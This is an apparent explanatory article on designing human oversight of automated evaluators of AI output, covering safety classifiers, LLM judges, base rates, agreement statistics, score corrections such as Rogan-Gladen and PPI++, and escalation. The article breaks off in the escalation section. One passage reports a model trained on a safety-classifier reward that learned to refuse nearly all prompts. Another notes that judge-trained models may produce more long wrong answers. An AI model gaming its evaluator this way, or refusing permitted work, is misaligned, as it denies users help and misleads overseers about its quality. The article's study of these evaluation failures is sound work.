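# Designing human oversight of automated evaluators of AI-generated content

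## Automated evaluators, their errors and the roles people can take

An automated evaluator is a program that labels or scores what an AI system produces. It might mark a chatbot's reply as harmful, give an essay seven out of ten, or report that generated code passes its tests. Developers use these programs because language models write far more than people can read. Human oversight of an automated evaluator means that people check its results, or set the rules it follows, so that someone notices when it goes wrong. People can do this in several different ways, each of which reveals only some of the evaluator's errors. Which errors stay hidden depends partly on how the evaluator works and partly on how rare the content it looks for is.

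### What goes in and what comes out

A safety filter is usually a classifier, a model trained to sort content into fixed categories. To build one, a developer gathers thousands of examples, labels them safe or unsafe under a written policy, and trains the model to reproduce the labels. As OpenAI notes in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the classifier never receives the policy itself. It learns whatever the examples labelled unsafe have in common, which may differ from what the policy's writers intended.

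The classifier takes in a conversation and returns a label. In a typical template, described in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), a study of safety filters, the input contains the conversation and a list of unsafe categories, and the output must read "safe" or "unsafe" on one line, with any violated categories on the next. Alibaba's Qwen Team, in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), added a middle label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on whose policy applies, and a further line stating whether the reply was a refusal. One version of Qwen3Guard labels each token (a word or a fragment of one) as a model generates it, so that a system can stop a harmful reply partway through. Human judgement contributes fairly little to this classifier. The team trained the main version on more than 1.19 million samples, and where a sample had no label, several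 Qwen models voted on one, with a small set of human annotations as the reference.

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores, grades or compares outputs, usually following instructions in a prompt. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) represents the judge as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where ŷ is the verdict, x is the output under evaluation, and C is everything supplied with it, which can include a rubric (the written criteria), a reference answer or worked examples. According to *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a judge can also explain its verdict and suggest improvements to the text.

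Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, describe the common formats: the judge picks the better of two answers or declares a tie, grades a single answer, or grades with a reference solution. The choice of format can change which answer is rated higher. Li and colleagues point out that a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, but still pick the second when comparing them directly.

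Some LLM judges now work as classifiers. The gpt-oss-safeguard models take a written policy along with the content and return a category and their reasoning. Developers can change the policy without retraining the model. However, OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and it costs less to run.

Software tests check generated code, or the state of a computer system after an AI agent has finished working on it, and return pass or fail without any learned judgement. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of issues from public Python projects, where a solution passes only if it repairs the failing tests and breaks none of the others. Tests are fast and repeatable, but literal. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, another agent benchmark.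 A researcher at the company then found that the grader penalised "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", and that some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. The model scored 95% after the team fixed these problems and gave it a less restrictive software scaffold, so the two figures do not show how much of the gap was due to the grader.

The effect of a wrong verdict depends on how the verdict is used. Some verdicts block outputs. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content and passes it to a larger reasoning model, whose label helps determine how the system responds. If harmful content is missed there, it can reach a user, and a false alarm can withhold a harmless answer. In a benchmark, the same errors shift scores, and they can change the ranking if they affect one model more than another.

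Verdicts can also serve as a training signal, but a model trained on them learns the evaluator's blind spots. The Qwen Team trained a small model with a reward of 1 whenever Qwen3Guard labelled both its reasoning and its reply safe, and 0 otherwise. On a test set made up mostly of harmful prompts, a separate classifier rated 100% of the trained model's replies safe, up from 64.7% before training. The refusal rate also rose, from 12.9% to 96.6%. (These figures are for the model without visible reasoning; the pattern was much the same with it.) A reviewer who checked the verdicts one at a time would have found little to correct, since a refusal is usually safe. The problem was that the reward measured only safety. When the team also rewarded helpfulness and penalised refusals, the refusal rate fell to 5.3% and the safety rate was still 98.1%.

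### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

Take "harmful" as the positive label. Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of truly harmful outputs that the evaluator flags. Specificity is the share of truly harmless outputs that it leaves unflagged. The base rate is the share of all outputs that are truly harmful. Someone who reads flags for a living will care most about precision, the share of flagged outputs that really are harmful, and precision follows from the other quantities. With sensitivity Se, specificity Sp and base rate p:

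precision = (Se × p) / (Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p))

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 1% are harmful, and a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity checks them all.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Precision is 90 out of 585, or about 15%. More than five flags in six are false alarms, although the classifier labels almost 95% of the outputs correctly. (A program that never flagged anything would get 99% right, which is one reason to distrust overall accuracy here.)

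Reviewing only the flagged outputs corrects false alarms but doesn't show how many harmful outputs the classifier missed. A reviewer who reads all 585 flags and makes no mistakes clears the 495 harmless outputs and confirms the 90 harmful ones. The reviewer never sees the other ten harmful outputs and can't tell from the flags how many there are. If a different system produced 180 harmful outputs and its classifier caught only half of them, with nearly the same specificity, it would raise the same 495 false alarms. The reviewer would again get 585 flags and confirm 90, but the classifier would have missed 90 harmful outputs instead of ten.

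Reviewing unflagged outputs also helps, but slowly. In the first system, about one unflagged output in 940 is harmful, so a reviewer who reads 100 at random has roughly a one-in-ten chance of finding a harmful one.

Real base rates can be far lower than 1%. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, a classifier with the sensitivity and specificity of the example would be right in fewer than one flag in a hundred. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It adds that any system that finds a useful share of the cases must accept some false positives. The base rate must itself be measured, often with the help of the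 same kind of classifier, and OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its estimates considerably.

This arithmetic assumes that the true label is known. In practice, "truly harmful" means harmful according to people applying some policy, and policies differ, so the same output from a classifier can be correct under one policy and an error under another. The Qwen Team tested its largest classifier on two public sets of user prompts, counting "controversial" first as unsafe (the strict reading) and then as safe (the loose reading). On Aegis, the strict reading scored 91.4 and the loose one 76.0 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall on a scale to 100. On OpenAI's moderation set, the strict reading scored 68.8 and the loose one 81.3.

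### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Developers often summarise an evaluator by how often it agrees with reference ratings, the human ratings that they treat as the standard. When one label dominates, two raters will agree most of the time even if neither pays attention. Cohen's kappa tries to remove that part:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance alone. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, interprets a value of 1 as perfect agreement, 0 as no better than chance, and a negative value as worse than chance.

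If the human ratings in the worked example are all correct, observed agreement is 0.9495. Cohen's version of chance agreement uses each rater's own rate of positive ("harmful") labels, which is 1% for the person and 5.85% for the classifier. If the two labelled independently at those rates, they would still agree on 93.3% of outputs. Kappa is therefore 0.25. *An Active Learning Approach for Rapid Characterization of Endothelial Cells*, a study of tumour images that uses kappa, gives 0.6 as the customary threshold for substantial agreement.

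If the same classifier is run on a test set in which half the outputs are harmful, raw agreement falls to 92.5% while kappa rises to 0.85. According to the tumour study, kappa depends on how common the positive label is and on how far the raters differ in their use of it. Kappa also depends on how chance is defined. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* lists several definitions, the simplest of which treats both raters as tossing fair coins and gives the original example a kappa of 0.90. A kappa reported without the base rate and the definition of chance is very hard to interpret.

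Even after correction for chance, high agreement with human raters does not show that an automated evaluator is reliable. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, then a leading model, agreed with human raters on 85% of pairs of answers, excluding ties, while the humans agreed with each other on 81%. But agreement ranged from about 70% when the two answering models were of similar quality to nearly 100% when one was much better, so the overall figure depends on how many easy pairs the sample contains. With the default prompt, the same model also passed a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials on maths questions.

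Two raters can choose the same label for different reasons. Suppose a person prefers correct answers and an automated judge prefers long ones. If correct answers also tend to be longer, the two raters' labels will usually match. The labels will differ only on unusual items, such as a short correct answer paired with a long wrong one, so a test set with few of these will yield high agreement and a respectable kappa. Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, but not for agreement that arises because length correlates with correctness. Once developers train a model on the judge's verdicts, long wrong answers may become more common.

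Human raters don't always agree with each other either. OpenAI found that clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies to users in distress as desirable or undesirable agreed in 71 to 77% of cases. An automated judge that matched one clinician in three-quarters of cases might therefore be doing about as well as a second clinician, but a quarter of the cases would still be in dispute.

### Six roles for people

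*How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, an essay by a researcher who builds evaluation tools, observes that most evaluation software uses people either to correct the automated evaluator's scores or to grade examples before the evaluator does. Correcting is the simplest role. The reviewer sees an output with the evaluator's label and changes the label if it looks wrong, and developers often give the corrections back to the evaluator as examples. This role is meant to catch wrong labels on the items the reviewer sees. If the reviewer sees only flagged items, the only errors to catch are false alarms. Seeing the label also exposes the reviewer to anchoring, the pull of a first suggestion on a later judgement.

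A person who rates outputs before seeing the automated evaluator's verdicts cannot be influenced by them. A developer can use these ratings to tune the evaluator's prompt or detect drift in its behaviour. Independent rating is meant to catch errors that a reviewer might accept after seeing a plausible verdict. These include problems the evaluator missed, provided that the rated set contains outputs it passed. The work is slow, and according to the essay, a single score for a long answer under a complex rubric is hard to produce and interpret.

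Escalation sends a case to a person when the evaluator's confidence is low or the stakes are high. Triggers could include Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label or the answer "Unknown", which Anthropic advises developers to allow when a judge lacks the information to decide. Escalation is meant to catch mistakes near the boundary between labels and use scarce expert time there. Escalation based on uncertainty misses mistakes made with high confidence. If the classifier in the worked example gave its ten missed outputs very low scores for harm, none of them would reach an expert this way.

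An audit sample is meant to find misses of that sort. It is a set of outputs drawn at random, with known probabilities, for humans to rate regardless of the evaluator's verdict. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) gives an example, though its classifier is applied to security rules that developers write for coding agents rather than to AI outputs. It labels whether the agent has a built-in control to match each rule. The researchers sorted the rules into three groups by the classifier's verdict and drew 60 from each. Two annotators then labelled all 180 without seeing the classifier's answer or each other's. Because the groups differed in size, each sampled rule represented about 63 rules in the largest group and about 2.4 in the smallest.

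The classifier estimated that 16.6% of rules had a matching control, but the share was 4.4% under the strict human standard. Its estimated recall was 1.000 and its precision 0.350, so its errors came from crediting too many rules with a matching control. The perfect recall is uncertain, because a single miss in the largest group would have counted as about 63 misses. Human ratings like these also allow statisticians to correct the evaluator's overall rates for bias.

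Some errors can't be found by reading the text, however carefully. An agent may report that it has booked a flight, for example, and only the airline's database can confirm it. Some evaluators, described by You and colleagues, run code, inspect files or retrieve documents before reaching a verdict, for instance to check a stated drug dose against current prescribing information. The machine usually gives the verdict in those systems, but a designer can instead have it give the evidence to a person, who decides. Judging with machine-gathered evidence is meant to catch false claims that the reviewer lacks the time or access to check alone, though the reviewer then depends on the machine having found the right evidence.

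In the remaining role, people can write the criteria before grading starts, as a programmer does in writing a test, or as outside clinicians partly do when they review OpenAI's definitions of a harmful reply. The essay *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* favours having experts name the facts that a good answer must contain and a language model do the laborious work of checking each answer for them. This role is meant to catch faults in the standard itself, like the reward that encouraged a model to refuse nearly everything. Anthropic says two experts in the field should independently reach the same pass or fail verdict when they apply the criteria. However, the criteria may still change during grading. The essay cites 2024 work by Shankar and colleagues, who found that people revise their criteria as they grade, and that some criteria depend on the particular outputs they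 see.

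## Statistical theory: correcting automated scores with human ratings

Suppose an LLM judge grades 10,000 of a model's answers and passes 70%. The developer wants to know what share people would have passed, but can have people rate only a couple of hundred. Statisticians have several ways to estimate that share by combining a small set of human ratings with a large set of automated ones. These methods correct the overall rate but not the individual verdicts, so a developer who learns that people would have passed 60% still doesn't know which of the passed answers people would have failed.

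### The Rogan-Gladen correction

With "pass" as the positive label, sensitivity (Se) is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity (Sp) the share of bad ones that it rejects. Let θ be the true share of good answers. The judge's pass rate p is made up of good answers rightly passed and bad answers wrongly passed:

p = θ × Se + (1 − θ) × (1 − Sp)

Multiplying out gives p = θ × (Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp). Solving for θ gives the estimator that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect diagnostic tests:

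θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges. They estimate sensitivity and specificity from a reference set of outputs that both people and the judge have labelled.

If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.60, a pass rate of 70% corrects to 0.30 / 0.50, or 60%. A count confirms this. If 600 of 1,000 answers are good, the judge passes 540 of them and 160 of the 400 bad ones, for a total of 700, or 70%.

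This judge's raw rate is too high when the true rate is below 80% and too low when it is above 80%, so a model that is right 90% of the time scores 85%. The judge also halves the differences between models, because Se + Sp − 1 is 0.5, so a ten-point improvement shows up as five points.

The correction depends on the two error rates being right for the outputs in question. Suppose the developer measured them on an older model, and a new model's wrong answers are more persuasive, so that the judge's specificity on them is really 0.50. The same 70% pass rate now corrects to 0.20 / 0.40, or 50%. Nothing in the raw score reveals the change. A developer who kept using the old specificity would report 60% and be ten points out. In general, if only the specificity is wrong, the error in the result is

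(1 − θ) × (Sp assumed − Sp true) / (Se + Sp assumed − 1)

Here the estimate is off by 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.1, or 10 points. The denominator is Youden's J, a standard measure of test quality that is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers at the same rate. If J had been 0.2, the same small error in specificity would have shifted the estimate by 25 points.

Correcting the scores is even harder when the content is rare. The harm classifier in the earlier worked example, with "harmful" as the positive label, flagged 5.85% of outputs when 1% were truly harmful. With the classifier's true sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.95, the formula recovers the 1%. If the developer assumed a specificity of 0.96, the formula would give 2.2%, and at 0.94 it would give a negative number. Distinguishing 0.94 from 0.96 takes many human ratings of harmless outputs. Estimating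 sensitivity is also difficult, because a simple random sample of 200 outputs would contain only about two harmful ones.

### How precise is the corrected rate?

Uncertainty about the judge's error rates carries over into the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance, where n is the number of outputs that only the judge has rated, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of truly good and truly bad outputs in the reference set:

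Var(θ̂) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Running the judge on more outputs shrinks only the first term. Shrinking the other two requires more human ratings. Dividing by J squared increases all three.

In a simulation by Lee and colleagues with 1,000 judged outputs and 200 reference ratings, 95% intervals built this way contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals built around the raw score almost never contained it, except at a few values of the true rate.

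A valid interval can still be wide. Suppose the judge has sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.60, the true pass rate is 60%, and 200 answers are drawn at random for human rating, so that about 120 are good and 80 bad. Even with unlimited judge ratings, the 95% interval from the Rogan-Gladen formula is 60% plus or minus 10.7 points. Averaging the 200 human ratings and ignoring the judge would give plus or minus 6.8 points. The Rogan-Gladen interval is wider because the formula uses the human ratings only to estimate the judge's error rates, and discards their direct evidence about the pass rate.

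Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge does better than human ratings alone. For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, both must be at least about 0.85, and higher when the true rate is far from 50%. They tested seven judges on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on which of two models gave the better reply. None qualified, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini did qualify, so whether a judge qualifies depends on the task as well as the model.

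The developer can get by with fewer human ratings by choosing how many good and how many bad outputs people rate, because the formula needs only the judge's error rate on each type. Lee and colleagues suggest rating about ten of each type to estimate the error rates roughly, then using the remaining ratings on whichever type contributes more uncertainty. For rare harmful content, this could mean deliberately collecting harmful examples. These may be more blatant than those that occur naturally, in which case the judge's measured sensitivity will be too high.

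### PPI++

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) keeps the direct evidence that the Rogan-Gladen formula discards. PPI++ is a refinement that also decides how much weight to put on the judge. The procedure is short:

1. People rate a random sample of m outputs, which gives a human pass rate.
2. The judge rates the same m outputs, and a further n outputs that no person rates.
3. The analyst subtracts the judge's pass rate on the sample from its pass rate on the other outputs. The result estimates whether the sample happened to be harder or easier than the rest.
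4. The analyst multiplies that difference by a weight, λ, and adds it to the human pass rate.

As a formula:

θ̂ = human rate (sample) + λ × [judge rate (rest) − judge rate (sample)]

If the judge is too lenient by the same average amount in both sets, the leniency cancels in the subtraction. That is why the estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, even if the judge is poor. Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives plain PPI. PPI++ uses the value that minimises the variance:

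λ* = Cov(human, judge) / [(1 + m/n) × Var(judge)]

Suppose people pass 56% of a sample of 200 answers, while the judge passes 66% of the same sample and 70% of another 10,000 answers. The judge's four-point gap suggests that the sample was a little harder than average. With the error rates of the running example, the best λ is 0.56, so the estimate is 56 + 0.56 × 4, or 58.2%. Plain PPI would add the full four points and give 60%.

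With unlimited automated ratings, the variance of PPI++ is the variance of a human-only average multiplied by (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the human and automated ratings. The running example's judge agrees with people on 78% of answers, but its ρ² is only 0.29. The table applies the variance formulas to this judge, with 200 human ratings and unlimited automated ones.

| Method | 95% interval around 60% | Human ratings that would give the same precision alone |
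|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | ± 10.7 points | 80 |
| Human ratings only | ± 6.8 points | 200 |
| PPI (λ = 1) | ± 6.4 points | 229 |
| PPI++ (λ = 0.57) | ± 5.7 points | 280 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has a strictly smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples. They also showed that for yes-or-no ratings, PPI++ with the best λ matches the most efficient estimator available under their assumptions. In their simulations, the efficient estimator beat plain PPI across a wide range of settings, and both beat Rogan-Gladen.

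Those results assume that the human-rated outputs are a random sample of the outputs being measured. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen because the human-rated outputs are often older than the ones being tested. Suppose the human-rated outputs came from a model with a true pass rate of 60%, and the developer now tests a weaker model with a true pass rate of 40%. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, it passes 60% of the new outputs. Rogan-Gladen gives 0.20 / 0.50 = 40%, which is correct. Plain PPI starts from the old human rate of 60%, subtracts the ten-point drop in the judge's pass rate, and gives 50%. PPI++ puts less weight on the judge, so its estimate stays closer to the old human rate, at about 54%.

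In a simulation of this kind, Lee and colleagues held the true rate in the test data at 50% and varied it in the reference set from 25% to 75%. Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased, while PPI and the other corrections they compared did not. So these papers disagree mostly about what stays constant. A fresh random sample of the outputs under test satisfies both sets of assumptions, and PPI++ makes better use of it. An old sample can support only Rogan-Gladen, and only if the judge makes the same errors on the new outputs as on the old.

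### Reusing reference ratings across models

Developers would like to collect human ratings for one reference set and reuse them for every model they release. This is reasonable if a judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is right, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a judge can detect one model's mistakes much more easily than another's.

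Fiedler simulated comparisons between two models whose true accuracies differed by five points. The judge was weak, with a J of 0.3 on one model's answers, and Fiedler gradually raised its J on the other's. As the gap in J grew, Rogan-Gladen with shared reference ratings became more biased. Once the gap reached 0.3, the corrected comparison was more biased than the raw one, and its intervals missed the true difference more often. PPI++ with separate ratings for each model stayed comparatively stable.

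He found similar gaps in real data. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. In maths, Gemma 4's J was 0.64 on one model's answers and 0.67 on the other's, a difference that chance could explain. In biology, it was 0.18 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 on Qwen's, with a 95% interval for the difference of −0.51 to −0.19. Mistral Large's J showed a similar gap in biology, with values of 0.09 and 0.38. Sharing reference ratings in biology could reverse the result, and in one comparison it produced a confidently negative estimate of a positive difference.

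Fiedler recommends reporting J for every model, and the difference in J between models, before trusting a corrected comparison. If the interval for that difference excludes zero, the models shouldn't share reference ratings. If it includes zero, sharing may still be unsafe, since a small sample can easily miss a real difference. The snag is that this check needs human ratings of each model's answers, which are what the developer hoped to avoid paying for. Once the check has shown a judge to be stable across a particular set of models, later evaluations of those models can share ratings and recover some of the cost. (Error rates that differ between groups of people can distort comparisons between the groups in the same way.)

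### How many human ratings are enough?

The methods above start from an existing reference set. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, instead starts from the precision an evaluator needs and works out how many human ratings that requires. She criticises the common practice of collecting some expert ratings, showing that an LLM judge agrees with them well enough, and then relying on the judge alone. Her design keeps the human ratings in the final estimate.

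The judge rates all N outputs, and people then rate an audit sample, for which each output has a probability π of selection. The analyst uses the judge's ratings to predict the human rating of every output. For each output that people rated, the analyst adds to the prediction the human rating minus the prediction, multiplied by 1/π so that the output also represents similar ones that nobody reviewed. This estimator is called doubly robust because it stays valid if either the prediction model or the selection probabilities are correct. The investigator sets the probabilities, so the estimate remains valid even if the judge predicts badly.

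Let n* be the number of human ratings that would give the required precision without a judge, σ² the variance of the human ratings, and R² the squared correlation between human ratings and the predictions. The design must satisfy

σ²/n* ≈ (1/N) × [σ² + ((1 − π)/π) × σ² × (1 − R²)]

The left side is the target variance. On the right, the first term is the variance if people had rated all N outputs, and the second is the penalty for rating only some of them. The penalty grows as people review fewer outputs and as the judge predicts their ratings less well. The number of human ratings is n = πN, and solving for it gives

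n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

With an R² of 0.7 and 2,000 judge ratings, 65 human ratings (n = 600 / 9.3, rounded up) give the same precision as 200 human ratings alone. As the number of judge ratings, N, grows, the number of human ratings needed falls towards 200 × (1 − R²), or 60, but never below it. The first 400 judge ratings provide most of this reduction, lowering the requirement from 200 to 93.

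A judge that correlates weakly with human ratings can replace few of them, however many outputs it rates. Suppose a developer wants the precision of 100 human ratings. If R² is 0.1, doubling the judge ratings from 200 to 400 reduces the human ratings needed from 95 to 92. If R² is 0.8, it reduces them from 33 to 25. The judge in the running example has a ρ² of 0.29, so matching the precision of 200 human ratings would always take at least 143 human ratings.

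Judges often do better on some kinds of output than others. Kim considers two groups of 500 outputs, with an R² of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. Matching the precision of 200 human ratings takes at least 94 ratings, 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. A poor allocation, with 150 from the first and 45 from the second, takes 195. The gap between 94 and 195 overstates the usual benefit of careful allocation, because sampling both groups at the same rate would, by her formula, need only about 101 ratings, and the best allocation saves about 7% of those. In Kim's wider comparison, the saving over uniform sampling reached 12.9% when the groups differed greatly (0.8 against 0.1) and was barely above 2% when they differed moderately (0.6 against 0.3).

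Sending human raters more of the kinds of outputs that the judge scores inaccurately resembles escalation by confidence. But selection within each group of outputs is random, so the human ratings can still correct the estimate for outputs that nobody reviewed.

The design's weak point is R², which the investigator has to estimate from a pilot study. If the pilot estimate is 0.7 but the true value is 0.5, the 65 human ratings will give the precision of about 126 ratings rather than 200. Kim advises planning with a deliberately low R² or trying a range of plausible values.

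### A limit on what a judge can save

With an R² of 0.7, each human rating is worth up to 3.3 ratings used without a judge, since 1 / (1 − 0.7) is about 3.3. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that savings this large are impossible in an important case, where the judge is no better at the task than the model it evaluates. R² then can't exceed 0.5, so even the best possible correction is equivalent to at most doubling the number of human ratings, however many outputs the judge rates. Matching the precision of 200 human ratings would take at least 100.

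For example, suppose a model answers 1,000 true-or-false questions and gets 900 right, and a judge that would also get 90% right grades the answers. If the judge's 100 errors are all rejections of correct answers, it passes 800 correct answers and no wrong ones. The squared correlation is 0.44, and each human rating is worth 1.8. If the judge's errors are all acceptances of wrong answers, it passes everything. Its verdicts are still right 90% of the time, but they contain no information. When the model is usually right, there are few wrong answers to find, and a judge that makes as many mistakes as the model can easily miss them all or reject just as many correct ones.

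Agreement alone is therefore a poor guide to savings, and an equally poor guide to rankings. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with agreement r can misstate a model's score by as much as 1 − r in either direction. With 85% agreement, uncorrected scores are guaranteed to rank two models correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 30 percentage points. In the worst case, the ranking is reversed. This happens if every model under test correctly answers all the two-choice questions that the judge gets right, and some others. Each additional correct answer then differs from the judge's, so the best model receives the lowest score.

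The bound applies when humans give yes-or-no ratings to a random sample of the outputs under test and the correction is unbiased. A slightly weaker version holds when the judge gives continuous scores. Most importantly, the judge must be no more accurate than the model it evaluates. The bound therefore does not cover strong judges grading much weaker models, and it might not cover a modest judge that has a reference answer or can run the code it is grading. In experiments with models available in 2024, on the MMLU and MT-Bench benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues rarely saw savings above a factor of two, and only when leading models judged substantially weaker ones.

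With a large random reference set and unlimited judge ratings, Lee and colleagues' condition for Rogan-Gladen to beat human ratings alone works out to a squared correlation of at least one half. So where the bound applies, Rogan-Gladen does no better than averaging the human ratings. PPI++ can still help there, by up to a factor of two.

Accepting some bias is another way to get a more accurate estimate from few ratings. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but allow the error rates to vary only within a range that the human-rated data make plausible. This keeps a few unrepresentative ratings from producing implausible error rates, but the estimate is biased if the true error rates lie outside the range. The method reduced mean squared error, which counts both bias and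 variance, by up to about 9% compared with alternatives that didn't divide the data into groups. A version that grouped outputs by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when human ratings were scarcest, which is also when a developer is least able to check that the range is right.

### When the human ratings are wrong or in dispute

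Every method so far treats the human rating as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that raters agree or have a set way to settle disputes, and Kim notes that her framework doesn't address unreliable raters. If the human ratings are wrong, statistics can't remove the resulting error.

If the human raters in the running example mislabel 10% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, and their mistakes are unrelated to the judge's, they will pass 58% of answers when 60% are truly good. PPI++ and Rogan-Gladen will both converge to 58% as the data grow. The judge will also look worse than it is, with an apparent specificity of 0.53 rather than 0.60. If the raters and the judge make the same mistakes, perhaps because the raters saw the judge's suggestions first, the judge will look better than it is. When harmful content is rare, even careful raters can greatly overstate how common it is. If 1% of outputs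 are harmful, and raters catch all of them but wrongly mark 2% of the harmless ones as harmful, the measured rate will be about 3%.

Having several people rate each output and taking the majority label reduces errors of this kind, as long as the raters don't all make the same mistake. But people also disagree because they hold different standards, for example about what is offensive, and a majority vote hides that disagreement. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* illustrates this with two comments that get the same label from the largest group of raters, although raters disagree far more about one than the other.

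*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, examines how to divide a fixed budget between the number of items and the number of raters per item. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*, the researchers built a simulator from five real datasets on toxicity, chatbot safety and offensiveness across cultures. They used it to generate ratings for two models, one worse than the other by a controlled amount, and tested thousands of ways of dividing the budget to see which detected the difference reliably.

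The usual one to five raters per item were often too few. Reliable results that captured the range of opinion generally required more than ten. About 1,000 ratings in total were often enough if researchers struck a good balance between the number of items and the number of raters per item, but a bad balance could give unreliable results even with many more ratings.

The Decoder reports that the best balance between the number of items and the number of raters per item depended on the measure, so ten raters is not a universal rule. Many items with a few raters each worked best for testing whether a model matches the majority label. Fewer items with many more raters each worked better for comparing the whole spread of opinion, and measures of this kind needed the fewest ratings in total. An earlier paper, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), reported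 that with a fixed total, as many as 100 ratings per item could give more reproducible comparisons than fewer ratings on more items.

For a plain pass rate, the arithmetic favours breadth. If N items each receive K independent ratings, the variance of the average rating is

(variance between items) / N + (variance between raters on the same item) / (N × K)

With the total number of ratings, N × K, fixed, only the first term can change, and it is smallest when every rating goes to a new item. A developer who wants a single average, as in Kim's design, therefore gains little from having ten people rate each output. But finding out how many outputs people sharply disagree about requires more than one rating per output.

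That formula assumes that every rating comes from a different person. In practice, the same few people rate many items, and a strict rater is strict on all of them. Averaging out these habits requires more people rather than more items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for raters' behaviour across items made differences between models look less certain and raised the budget needed to establish them. The best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on DICES, a chatbot safety dataset, and from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset. These figures are specific to the datasets and measures used, but evaluators who treat repeated ratings from one person as independent will tend to be overconfident.

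Published evaluations rarely contain enough detail to judge any of this. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, reviewed 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025 that used people to evaluate long generated texts. Among papers that reported these counts, the medians were three raters and 170 rated samples. No paper used a power analysis, the standard calculation of how large a sample a study needs. Only 46% reported any measure of agreement between raters, and about 30% described how they resolved disagreements, most often by majority vote. About half included the guidelines raters followed.

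These figures probably make the field look better than it is, since Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information on a point, however thin. Their own task wasn't clear-cut either. In a training exercise, their coders reached a kappa of only about 0.5 on yes-or-no questions about the papers. Not reporting agreement between raters is sometimes defensible, for instance when they settle every case by discussion. But Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in reporting among papers that used human ratings to test an LLM judge. If such a paper doesn't report how often the human raters disagreed with each other, a reader can't tell how much of the difference between the judge and the humans is the judge's error.

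## Theory of escalation: which cases to send to people

People have to read outputs to correct individual verdicts rather than an overall score, and someone must choose which outputs they read. Under selective prediction, the automated evaluator decides the cases where its confidence exceeds a threshold and abstains on the rest, which can go to people. Learning to defer also predicts how well a person would do on each case, and escalates a case only if the person is likely to do better than the evaluator.

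### The gain over automation alone

Suppose an evaluator escalates a share e of its cases. Let M₁ be its accuracy on the cases it keeps, M₂ its accuracy on the escalated cases, and H₂ the reviewers' accuracy on those same escalated cases. Then

machine alone = (1 − e) × M₁ + e × M₂

with escalation = (1 − e) × M₁ + e × H₂

The kept cases contribute the same amount to both totals, so subtracting leaves

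gain = e × (H₂ − M₂)

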